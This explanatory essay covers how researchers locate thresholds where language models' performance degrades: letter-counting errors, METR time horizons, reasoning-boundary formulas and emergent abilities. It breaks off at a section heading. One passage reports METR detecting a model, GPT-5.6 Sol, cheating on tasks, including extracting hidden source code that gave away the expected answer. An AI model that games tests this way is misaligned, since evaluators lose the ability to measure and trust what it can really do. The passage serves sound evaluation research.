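# Cognitive Boundaries of Language Models: Defining and Locating Where Processing Degrades or Changes

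## What a cognitive boundary is

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It often handles a kind of task reliably up to some point, then starts to fail, guess, or reach its answers in a different way. A cognitive boundary is the region of task difficulty or input type where the model's success rate, pattern of errors, or internal processing changes markedly. A threshold is a single number that summarizes a boundary on one scale of difficulty, such as the input length at which success drops to 50%.

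Using the word "cognitive" here doesn't require believing that a model thinks. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of animals, use the word in an equally modest sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* follows Sara Shettleworth in describing cognition as the mechanisms by which animals "acquire, process, store and act upon information".

### How a model processes text

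Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or frequent pieces of words. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) explains why most developers choose units between single letters and whole words. A model that used single letters would need many predictions to produce a sentence, and one that used whole words would have to choose among too many candidates. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry".

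The network replaces each token with a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's list, and a small network then transforms each list separately. A token's list at a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. From the last token's hidden state at the final layer, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one. A single pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token.

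The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass contains the same number of successive steps whether the question is easy or hard. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that transformers, the architecture behind most current models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in one pass. A model can get around this limit with a chain of thought, which is intermediate text it writes before its answer. Each token of this text joins the input for the next pass. For example, a model asked for 17 + 25 + 38 may first write "42". That result was available only in the last layers, but once written it enters the first layer of the next pass, and the model has only 42 + 38 left to compute. In theory, each further token extends what the model can compute. Millière and Rathkopf also cite studies of network internals showing that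 models do use the intermediate tokens when they assemble the answer. A model's boundary when it answers directly can therefore be quite different from its boundary when it can write out intermediate steps.

### Four forms of a boundary

Suppose a researcher asks models to add up lists of small numbers and varies only the length of the list. (All figures here are invented.) One model has a 1% chance of making an error on each number, whatever the length. Its accuracy declines gradually, from 90% on lists of ten to 61% on lists of fifty, and falls below 50% at sixty-nine. The threshold of sixty-nine is a good summary, but nothing breaks down at that length, because the sixty-ninth number is no harder than the third.

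Another model is right on 97% of lists of up to twenty numbers but only 5% of lists of twenty-four. A constant rate of slips could not produce such an abrupt drop, so the explanation must instead be that something that works at twenty numbers has stopped working by twenty-four.

Accuracy can also stay level while the errors change. Imagine a model that adds lists of numbers and is right 60% of the time, both on lists of ten and on lists of thirty. On the short lists, its wrong sums are off by exactly one of the numbers in the list, as if it had skipped that number. On the long lists, its wrong sums are round figures near the total. The model has probably switched from adding to estimating, but a plot of its accuracy would be flat. A comparison between real models, rather than between input lengths, also shows different errors at similar accuracy. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*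 (2026) reports that several small open models counted letters with close to the 33% accuracy expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models overwhelmingly answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts.

The last form of boundary doesn't show in the model's answers. A model might recall the sum of two single digits from training and work out longer sums column by column, and get both right. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) looks for such changes, and defines an algorithmic phase transition as a change in the task that is enough to change which subcircuit, or working part of the network, performs it. It found that Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, used different circuits for additions with different numbers of digits. Researchers have to choose a measure and a cut-off to decide whether two circuits count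 as different, so this form of boundary is less clear-cut than a fall in accuracy. Different circuits can also coexist. Millière and Rathkopf describe small transformers, trained on clock-style arithmetic, that contained several circuits for the same task at once, and a cruder circuit may interfere with a better one. They also warn against treating an unfamiliar method as a defect, because a model with a general method of addition is competent at addition whether or not people add that way.

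### Capability, representation and expressivity

A capability limit is a failure that persists under every reasonable way of prompting, sampling or training that anyone has tried. The term describes a model's behaviour without specifying its cause. Calling a failure a capability limit is always provisional, because an untried method might overcome it.

A representational limit is more specific. The model fails because its hidden states do not carry the needed information in a form it can use. For the case where the information is missing altogether, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives the underlying mathematics. Let V be the quantity in question, say the number of r's in a word, H the hidden state that produces the answer, and Y the answer. The model computes Y from H, so

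I(V; Y) ≤ I(V; H),

where I measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. The answer cannot contain more information about the count than the hidden state does. The paper also works out how much information a given accuracy requires. If V has M equally likely values and the error rate is ε, the answer must carry at least

log M − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1)

bits, where h(ε) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. With four possible counts and 90% accuracy this comes to about 1.37 bits. A hidden state with less than that cannot support 90% accuracy, however cleverly the later computation uses it. The inequality runs one way only, though. A hidden state can hold the count while the answer ignores it, which is a read-out failure, and researchers look for such cases with linear probes (simple classifiers trained on hidden states) and interventions (changes to hidden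 states while the model runs).

An expressivity limit is a mathematical proof that an architecture of a given depth and numerical precision cannot compute some function for all input lengths. The term "representational" can be confusing here, because one could also say that such an architecture cannot *represent* the function. Missing information is a property of one trained model, and other weights in the same architecture might well have supplied it. An expressivity proof covers every possible setting of the weights, but it may not apply to short inputs. Letter counting illustrates the difference. Fu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that ties how many letters a transformer can count to the size of certain attention and embedding parameters, and they note that many current models exceed the required size. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024)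 similarly estimates that models with the usual number of layers should be able to count to about ten internally. Three r's are well within that range, so an expressivity limit does not explain why a model miscounts them.

### One wrong answer, several explanations

Say a model answers that "strawberry" contains two r's. There are three, one in "raw" and two in "berry".

Several different failures could produce the answer "two". The model may never have received information about the letters. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models* points out that training maps a token straight to its embedding without adding anything about its spelling, so the model may have no information on whether the token contains letters at all. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) lists tokenization among three main conjectures about failures of this sort. The model may also detect that "berry" contains an r but not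 that it contains two, or it may have the right count for each token and add the counts up wrongly. It may favour small counts, since most letters occur in a word once or not at all. Or the early layers may hold the correct count and the later ones suppress it, the sequence named in the title *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) cites a related finding, in which a late part of the network overwrote a correct count of repeated tokens.

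Further data make some explanations for letter-counting errors less likely. Fu and colleagues gave eight models a random sample of 10,000 words and asked them to count every letter in each word without writing out any working. GPT-4o, the best of them, made a mistake in 17% of the words, and most models made one in more than half. Errors were almost uncorrelated with how common a word was (rank correlations between −0.05 and 0.02), weakly correlated with its number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30), and most strongly correlated with its number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72). The models seldom reported letters that a word did not contain. When a letter occurred twice, they made mistakes about as often whether both copies were in the same token or in different ones.

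Fu and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the errors is counting, not tokenization. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a model could have information on which letters "berry" contains but not on how many times each occurs, and that would still be a tokenization problem. The comparison of one token with two is evidence against faulty addition as the only cause, since counting a double letter inside one token requires no addition across tokens. A bias toward small counts fits better, because most wrong answers were too low for letters that occurred two or three times. Most wrong answers were too high for letters that occurred once, but this is weaker evidence against the bias than it seems, since the only lower answer is zero and the models were good at detecting that a letter was present.

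A model can still miscount after writing out its steps. In a transcript in *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), a model spells the word correctly, numbers all ten letters and still answers two. The letters were in its own text as separate items, so a lack of spelling information cannot explain that mistake. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* describes a different error after long written working. The final answer was 6, the number of r's in the whole text so far, and in a longer case it was 8, the number in a recent stretch of the text.

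Correct answers are also hard to interpret. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading models of late 2025 answered the strawberry question correctly but got slight variants wrong, such as a misspelling with an extra r. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. Its evidence is a handful of screenshots from attempts to make the models fail, so it gives no error rate. The screenshots still show that a model may answer "three" because it counted the letters or because it was trained on the question.

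### Errors as evidence about the process

Comparative psychologists have faced this problem for decades. In one well-known task, an animal must get food out of a transparent tube without letting it drop into a trap. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* describes an experiment in which seven of eight rooks learned one version of the tube, and all seven then solved a second. Both tubes had a black disc under the trap, so the rooks could have succeeded by avoiding the disc, without understanding cause and effect. The experimenters then built two more tubes with no useful cue in common. One rook, Guillem, solved both, and the experimenters tentatively suggested that he had understood the causes. The paper argues that a sufficiently powerful form of learning by association could explain even Guillem's success.

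Many processes can produce the same behaviour, which Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call a many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. They contrast "success-testing", or checking whether an animal or machine solves a problem, with "signature-testing", or looking for the characteristic errors, biases and limits of a process. Success is compatible with too many hypotheses about the process behind it. Relying on it can also lead researchers into the "not-A-then-B error", where they rule out simple association and immediately conclude that the animal reasons as humans do. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) raises the same concern about artificial systems, whose outputs can match a brain's even when the computation is entirely different.

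Errors are informative because different processes go wrong in different ways. The Psychonomic Society's *Treating errors as the signal rather than noise* explains the psychologist Egon Brunswik's distinction between intuition, which makes many small errors, and analysis, which makes few but large ones. Someone who judges the area of a triangle by eye will usually be slightly off. Someone who uses the formula will usually be exactly right, but will be off by a factor of two if they forget to halve the product. A dozen wrong answers would show which person used which method, even though average accuracy might not. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) gives an example from animal research. Pigeons distinguish two numbers faster and more accurately when the numbers are further apart. Bastos and Taylor take this as a sign that pigeons represent numbers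 in order along a scale, which a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed.

One weakness of signature testing is that different processes can produce the same error pattern, just as they can produce the same success. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* cautions that similar-looking graphs do not imply similar underlying processes, though it also cites matching signatures in pigeons, monkeys and chimpanzees as support for a common process. In *Old ideas, new twist*, Razavi doubts that signature testing can overcome the stronger version of the many-to-one problem, and adds that some of the more conclusive animal studies already narrow down the hypotheses as the method's proponents recommend.

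An error pattern can distinguish between two explanations only on inputs where they predict different errors. For example, a model might undercount letters because it is biased toward small numbers or because it fails to register double letters inside a token. If spaces are added between the letters of "strawberry", so that each becomes its own token, a model that only misses double letters inside tokens should stop undercounting, while one biased toward small numbers should still answer too low. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models* uses this kind of manipulation, formatting strings in four ways to control how the tokenizer splits them. A late layer that overwrites a correct count could produce either pattern, so researchers have to examine the hidden states to detect it.

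## Measuring a threshold as a task gets harder

A researcher locates a boundary by making a task harder one level at a time and recording how often the model succeeds at each level. If the task is adding a list of numbers, the natural difficulty parameter (the one property that varies while the rest stay fixed) is the length of the list. The size of the numbers and the wording of the question should stay the same at every length, because otherwise bigger numbers or a clumsier question could cause a fall in accuracy.

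Each difficulty level needs new items, since a model may remember answers from its training data. Randomly generated lists make this unlikely. The researcher also has to fix the prompt, the scoring and the number of attempts in advance. The prompt can change the threshold a lot. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5 has a 50% threshold of only about three minutes of human work when it has to answer without a chain of thought.

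Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Asking each question several times averages out this randomness. The test still needs many different questions, because a hundred answers about one list are poor evidence of how the model does on other lists of the same length.

Even testing a model on 100 different lists leaves its threshold quite uncertain. Suppose a model is right on 50 out of 100 lists of 69 numbers. The 95% interval for its true accuracy at that length runs from about 40% to 60%. If the model makes errors at a constant rate per number, its 50% threshold could be from 52 to 94 numbers. Testing many lengths and fitting one curve to all the results narrows this range, because every length contributes to the estimate, but the researcher has to assume a shape for the curve.

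### The greatest difficulty above a chosen accuracy

One kind of threshold needs no curve. The researcher picks an acceptable accuracy K, such as 90%, and looks for the hardest level d at which the model still reaches it:

B_K = max {d : Acc(d) ≥ K}.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought*, call this number a reasoning boundary. They mostly tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, with accuracy cut-offs of 90% and 10%. Its accuracy at multiplication was above 90% for products up to 220,000 and below 10% for products over 2 million. They also had it plan solutions to mathematical word problems and checked the plans by hand. More than 90% of the plans were correct for problems with fewer than two steps, and fewer than 10% were correct for problems with more than four.

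The formula above differs from both versions that the group has published. The 2024 version has Acc(d) = K, which works for a smooth curve but can fail when difficulty is tested at discrete levels. If accuracy is 93% at two steps and 85% at three, no level satisfies the formula for K = 90%. *RBF++* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025), an extension of the framework, gives Acc(d) ≤ K, although its text describes the greatest difficulty at which accuracy "exceeds" the threshold. Taken literally, this inequality selects the levels where the model does badly, so a model that failed everything beyond three steps would have an infinite reasoning boundary. The sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the paper's results only make sense with ≥.

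Even with the corrected formula, a single easy level far up the scale can raise the threshold. In *RBF++*, when a model wrote its own problems, the only ones beyond the 10% line were special cases such as 25,000 × 1,000, which has a large product (25 million) but is easy because of the zeros. A safer definition requires accuracy to stay at or above K at every level up to d.

Most tasks need several abilities at once. A word problem needs both a plan and correct arithmetic, and Chen and colleagues propose a "combination law" for predicting the joint threshold from the separate ones. In *RBF++* it reads

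B(t₁, …, tₙ) ≈ 1 / [N₁/(B(t₁) − b₁) + … + Nₙ/(B(tₙ) − bₙ)],

where B(tᵢ) is the threshold for ability i alone, and Nᵢ and bᵢ are constants that rescale it. If planning and arithmetic have rescaled thresholds of 6 and 3, the joint threshold is 1/(1/6 + 1/3) = 2, which is lower than either.

The 2024 version also multiplies the sum by n − 1, which changes nothing for two abilities but halves the joint threshold for three. The newer form is more sensible. Describing arithmetic as two abilities instead of one doesn't change the model, but under the older law it would lower the predicted threshold unless the constants changed to compensate.

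As evidence, Chen and colleagues drew the predicted 90% and 10% lines over their results for arithmetic, word problems and questions that require several linked facts, and they report full agreement. But the law has two constants for every ability and can fit many patterns, so this agreement is weaker support than it sounds. Chen and colleagues also point out that a calculator should remove the arithmetic limit and leave only the planning limit. Accuracy on their word problems rose from 57% to 72% when the model could use tools, but any theory in which arithmetic errors cause some of the failures would predict a rise.

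A model can seem to have improved greatly or hardly at all, depending on the choice of K. Chen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning, which is used to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, raised the 10% threshold about a hundredfold but hardly changed the 90% threshold.

### The midpoint of a logistic curve

The other common threshold comes from a fitted curve. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, uses such a curve to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model may finish much faster.

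Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster. Each model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted the curve

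P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the two numbers they estimate for each model. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls. To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8 and solve for t, which gives h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

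Kwa and colleagues calculated confidence intervals with a bootstrap, refitting the curve to 10,000 random samples of the original results. For each sample, they drew families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then runs of each task. Drawing only runs would have made the estimates look too precise, because tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for models. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so they trust the trend between models more than any single model's horizon.

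*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new measurements, reports a 50% horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between ninety minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. Length leaves much of the difficulty unexplained, which is one reason to build ability profiles over many demands instead of using a single scale.

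Human time is also an awkward measure of difficulty because it depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better. Longer tasks can also come from a different source than shorter ones. In the 2025 data, success rates jump at around one minute, where one collection of tasks ends and another begins. A researcher who saw only the curve might mistake this jump for a boundary in the models.

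A midpoint is reliable only if enough tasks fall on both sides of it. METR considers measurements above sixteen hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in early 2026 METR (2026) described even its expanded set as nearly saturated. Above sixteen hours, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

### How scoring moves a threshold

Fitting the logistic curve requires every run to count as a success or a failure, but some tasks have a continuous score, such as how much faster a program became. Kwa and colleagues converted these scores using a pass mark based on human performance. For seven research engineering tasks, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. A higher pass mark would have shortened the models' measured horizons even if their work had been the same.

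Cheating has a much larger effect. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

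| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting every cheating run as a failure probably understates what Sol can do, because it might have solved some of these tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it avoided. Leaving them out removed all the data on several long tasks, which determine where the curve falls. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

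METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also suspects that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats. If so, a change of wording could move the measured horizon by hours without changing the model's ability.

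Automatic scoring also limits which tasks a threshold can cover. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that horizons on real research work are shorter than the benchmark suggests and have grown more slowly. The failed designs and Naam's argument are both reasons to read a time horizon as a threshold for self-contained software tasks with clear success criteria.

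### When every step can fail

The adding model that slips on 1% of numbers, whatever the length of the list, is one case of a general rule. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result, its chance of success is

P(n) = pⁿ.

Success falls to a level q at length n = ln q / ln p, the solution of pⁿ = q.

| Success per step | 80% threshold | 50% threshold | 20% threshold |
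|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.1 steps | 6.6 steps | 15 steps |
| 0.99 | 22 steps | 69 steps | 160 steps |
| 0.999 | 223 steps | 693 steps | 1,609 steps |

A more reliable model has higher thresholds, but its 20% threshold is always about seven times its 80% threshold, because the ratio, ln 0.2 / ln 0.8 ≈ 7.2, does not depend on p. A fixed p therefore cannot produce a fall as abrupt as the earlier one between lists of twenty and twenty-four numbers.

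Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies this model to METR's data, with minutes of human time in place of steps. If a language model has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, its 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. A language model with an eight-hour horizon would then have only a 25% chance of completing two eight-hour tasks in a row, short of the 50% that a sixteen-hour horizon requires.

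A constant failure rate also predicts a 50% horizon about three times as long as the 80% horizon. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates human task times from model performance, reports a 50% horizon of about two hours and an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes for the leading models, almost exactly this ratio. Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, so success in their data falls even more gradually than pⁿ.

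Ord suggests that one reason for such a gradual fall may be that some tasks are easier per minute than others. Suppose a model has p = 0.99 on half of its tasks and p = 0.9 on the other half. Its average success falls to 80% at about 4 steps but reaches 20% only at about 91. The second length is over twenty times the first, even though every task follows pⁿ with a constant failure rate per step.

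Human success rates in METR's data fall even more gradually. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. If their failure rate were constant, they would have succeeded only 0.4% of the time at twelve hours. Ord gives 6.25%, but that is the figure for six hours, so the gap is larger than he states. The slower decline may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, or because the average combines people of different skill.

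In Ord's own informal comparison, his exponential curve fits METR's results about as well as the logistic one, and it has one adjustable number instead of two. The curves differ little near the midpoint but a lot at high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours, the exponential curve predicts 99% success on tasks of up to about 100 seconds. A logistic curve whose 80% horizon is a sixth of its 50% horizon predicts 99% success only up to about 20 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

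GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate at planning falls more steeply with problem length than pⁿ predicts. If the model plans one-step problems correctly 90% of the time and each further step is equally hard, it should succeed on 59% of five-step problems. Chen and colleagues found that it succeeded on less than 10%. Longer problems may have contained harder steps, or the model may have lost track as its plan grew. The success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, but they are evidence against a constant error rate per step.

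This test only works if the difficulty parameter counts steps. Multiplication accuracy falls between six and seven digits, but the fall seems gradual if difficulty is measured by the size of the product, which increases ninefold over the same range.

Constant failure rates also lead to the combination law in *RBF++*. Suppose each step requires planning, which succeeds with probability p₁, and arithmetic, which succeeds with probability p₂. The chance of completing k steps is (p₁p₂)ᵏ, so the two failure rates add when expressed as logarithms. Each ability's threshold is inversely proportional to its failure rate, so the joint threshold is 1/(1/B₁ + 1/B₂). Extending this to n abilities adds a term for each one but no factor of n − 1. This gives the law a plausible basis, but planning is one of the abilities *RBF++* combines, and its accuracy falls over a narrow range, which suggests that its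 failure rate is not constant. The law may hold for some other reason, or its adjustable constants may mask the mismatch.

### Jumps that come from the score

Sudden changes also appear when researchers hold the task fixed and increase the size of the model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

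A series of ever larger models might write five-digit answers with each digit correct 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% of the time. If only a completely correct answer counts, their scores are 3%, 17%, 59% and 95%, and the ability seems to appear in the middle of the series. The average number of wrong digits in the same answers falls much more evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.05.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy appeared to jump with model size when answers had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer right, the improvement was smooth. They then generated more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance. A model that is right once in a thousand times will usually score zero on a hundred questions,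 so a small test can make a weak ability appear absent.

They also reviewed claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under exact match or multiple choice scoring, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced artificial jumps in image models' scores by counting a set of images as correct only if the model classified every one correctly.

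Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the choice of score can create a jump, and that it probably did in several well-known cases, but they say language models may still have emergent abilities. A smooth score also isn't always the right one. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with four correct digits out of five, so for that person the rise from 17% to 59% is real.

Their argument applies less to boundaries in task difficulty. All-or-nothing scoring makes accuracy rise steeply when p, the success rate per step, improves from one model to the next. When p stays fixed and the task gets longer, accuracy over n steps is pⁿ, which reaches 20% at about seven times the length at which it reaches 80%. All-or-nothing scoring alone therefore can't make accuracy fall over a narrow range of task lengths if the error rate per step is constant.

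Multiple-choice scoring, however, can make accuracy drop sharply over a small range of difficulty. Suppose a model always picks the likelier of two options, and on every question the probability it gives the right one falls from 52% at one level of difficulty to 48% at the next. Accuracy then drops from 100% to zero, although the probabilities have changed only slightly. Researchers can check for this by scoring the probabilities themselves. For tasks with many steps, they can estimate the error rate per step at each length. If that rate rises abruptly, as in the two-rate fit for counting discussed later, the abrupt change is in the model's performance on individual steps and not only in the final score.

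## Telling inability from a test that hides ability

A model that fails beyond some level of difficulty may lack the ability, or the test may not have brought it out. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers readily question whether a model's success reflects real ability, but seldom question whether its failure reflects real inability. Both questions depend on what it means for a model to be able to do something. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt an old philosophical analysis of human abilities, which holds that a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. On their account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try".

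### What trying means for a model

A model tries to do a task, in this sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task, which doesn't require intentions. Under the full definition, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, its output is reliably correct whenever it tries. These conditions include the prompt and the method of picking tokens. The model itself is just the network with its trained weights.

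Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". Suppose a user instructs the model to write 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly, but it would also write 57 for 24 + 34, so it isn't adding. A model can also pass the test while giving wrong answers. If its sums are always one too low, its answers still change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it is trying to add and failing.

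The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that picks every token at random. It has some chance of writing the right answer to any question, but it would be absurd to credit it with every ability.

To evaluate a model, Harding and Sharadin discard the outputs that aren't attempts and measure success on the rest, so a refusal doesn't count as evidence of inability. But a model that can't add may guess, and if its guesses vary with the wording, this procedure discards the answers that reveal the inability. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. It would also help if evaluators reported how many answers they discarded and why.

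Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, is a harder case. Suppose a model fails to add Roman numerals with every prompt anyone tries, but gets 95% right after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so by Harding and Sharadin's definition, the success belongs to a different model. They still accept the success as indirect evidence about the original model if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training. They also suggest that the computation required could measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

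But a little training can also teach a simple rule from scratch. A better check is whether the fine-tuned model succeeds on things the examples couldn't have taught it. If all the examples used Roman numerals up to XX, they contained no C or D, so a model that then adds CD and DC correctly must have learned the values of those letters earlier. Whether the ability is attributed to the original or the fine-tuned weights, this result rules out a capability limit, which by definition persists under training.

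### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. The two can differ, as when a student passes a test by cheating or panics and fails one on material they know. The distinction is easy to accept when applied to people, but researchers disagree about whether it applies to language models.

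Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, propose that a model's competence in a language lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings of words. To test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

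Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between a plausible and an implausible word ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), and judge the grammar of sentences singly and in pairs. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The less a question resembled word prediction, the more weakly its results correlated with the direct measurements. They conclude that a model's failure on a question about language is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the linguistic knowledge.

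Hu and Levy contrast this proposal with the view of the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. People who misread a sentence often recover when they get more time, but on Katzir's view more time would not help a model. Hu and Levy take his reasoning to be that the weights and the preceding text completely determine the next-word probabilities, and that the model computes these probabilities every time it runs, so nothing in it corresponds to tiredness or distraction.

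The claim about time no longer holds for models in general. Millière and Rathkopf describe work in which models did better on hard mathematics and science questions when they could write more text before answering. They also describe an experimental model that processes its hidden states repeatedly before it produces a word. In one question, someone putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars, and the model was asked what was too big. With the same weights and the same question, it favoured "jars" after few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

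Katzir's other argument is harder to answer, because it also counts against Hu and Levy's proposal. The network computes a string probability from a particular input, just as it computes an answer to a question, and nothing in the network makes the first knowledge and the second mere performance. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. On that definition, both measurements are performances, and string probabilities provide better conditions for testing grammar because they depend less on the model's other abilities. They are less useful for testing abilities such as planning, and developers don't always provide them. OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted.

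### Demands unrelated to the ability

Developmental psychologists call a difficulty that a test adds to the ability in question an auxiliary task demand. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects that someone names, well before they can talk, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands hold back weaker models more than stronger ones. They tested thirteen open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in a harder and an easier format for each of four abilities:

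| Ability | Harder format | Easier format |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Solving problems with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about the next word | Read the word's probability directly |
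| Recognizing grammatical sentences | Say which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

Models generally did better in the easier format, and the gap between formats tended to be smaller in larger models. This trend was statistically significant for every ability except the problems with tempting answers, where larger models often preferred the tempting answer in both formats. On the two written tasks, however, the gap for the Pythia models stayed roughly the same at every size. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points during its training. On digit patterns and word prediction, the model showed the ability earlier in the easier format.

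Part of the gap on the first two tasks may come from guessing. A model with no ability would be right half the time when it compares two answers, but almost never when it has to write one. The weakest models would then show the largest gap without having any hidden ability. Guessing can't explain the gap on the grammar test, where it gives 50% in both formats, or on word prediction, where Hu and Frank compared probabilities instead of counting correct answers. These two tasks are therefore better evidence that a test can hide what a small model has learned.

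Researchers don't always agree on which demands are auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?". Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or surpass average human performance on analogy problems that included such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do poorly unless they can run code. Counting is auxiliary if the claim is about analogy, but not if it is about solving shuffled puzzles. A similar disagreement concerns puzzle tests that require a model to write out every move.

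### Calculating a limit and rejecting what exceeds it

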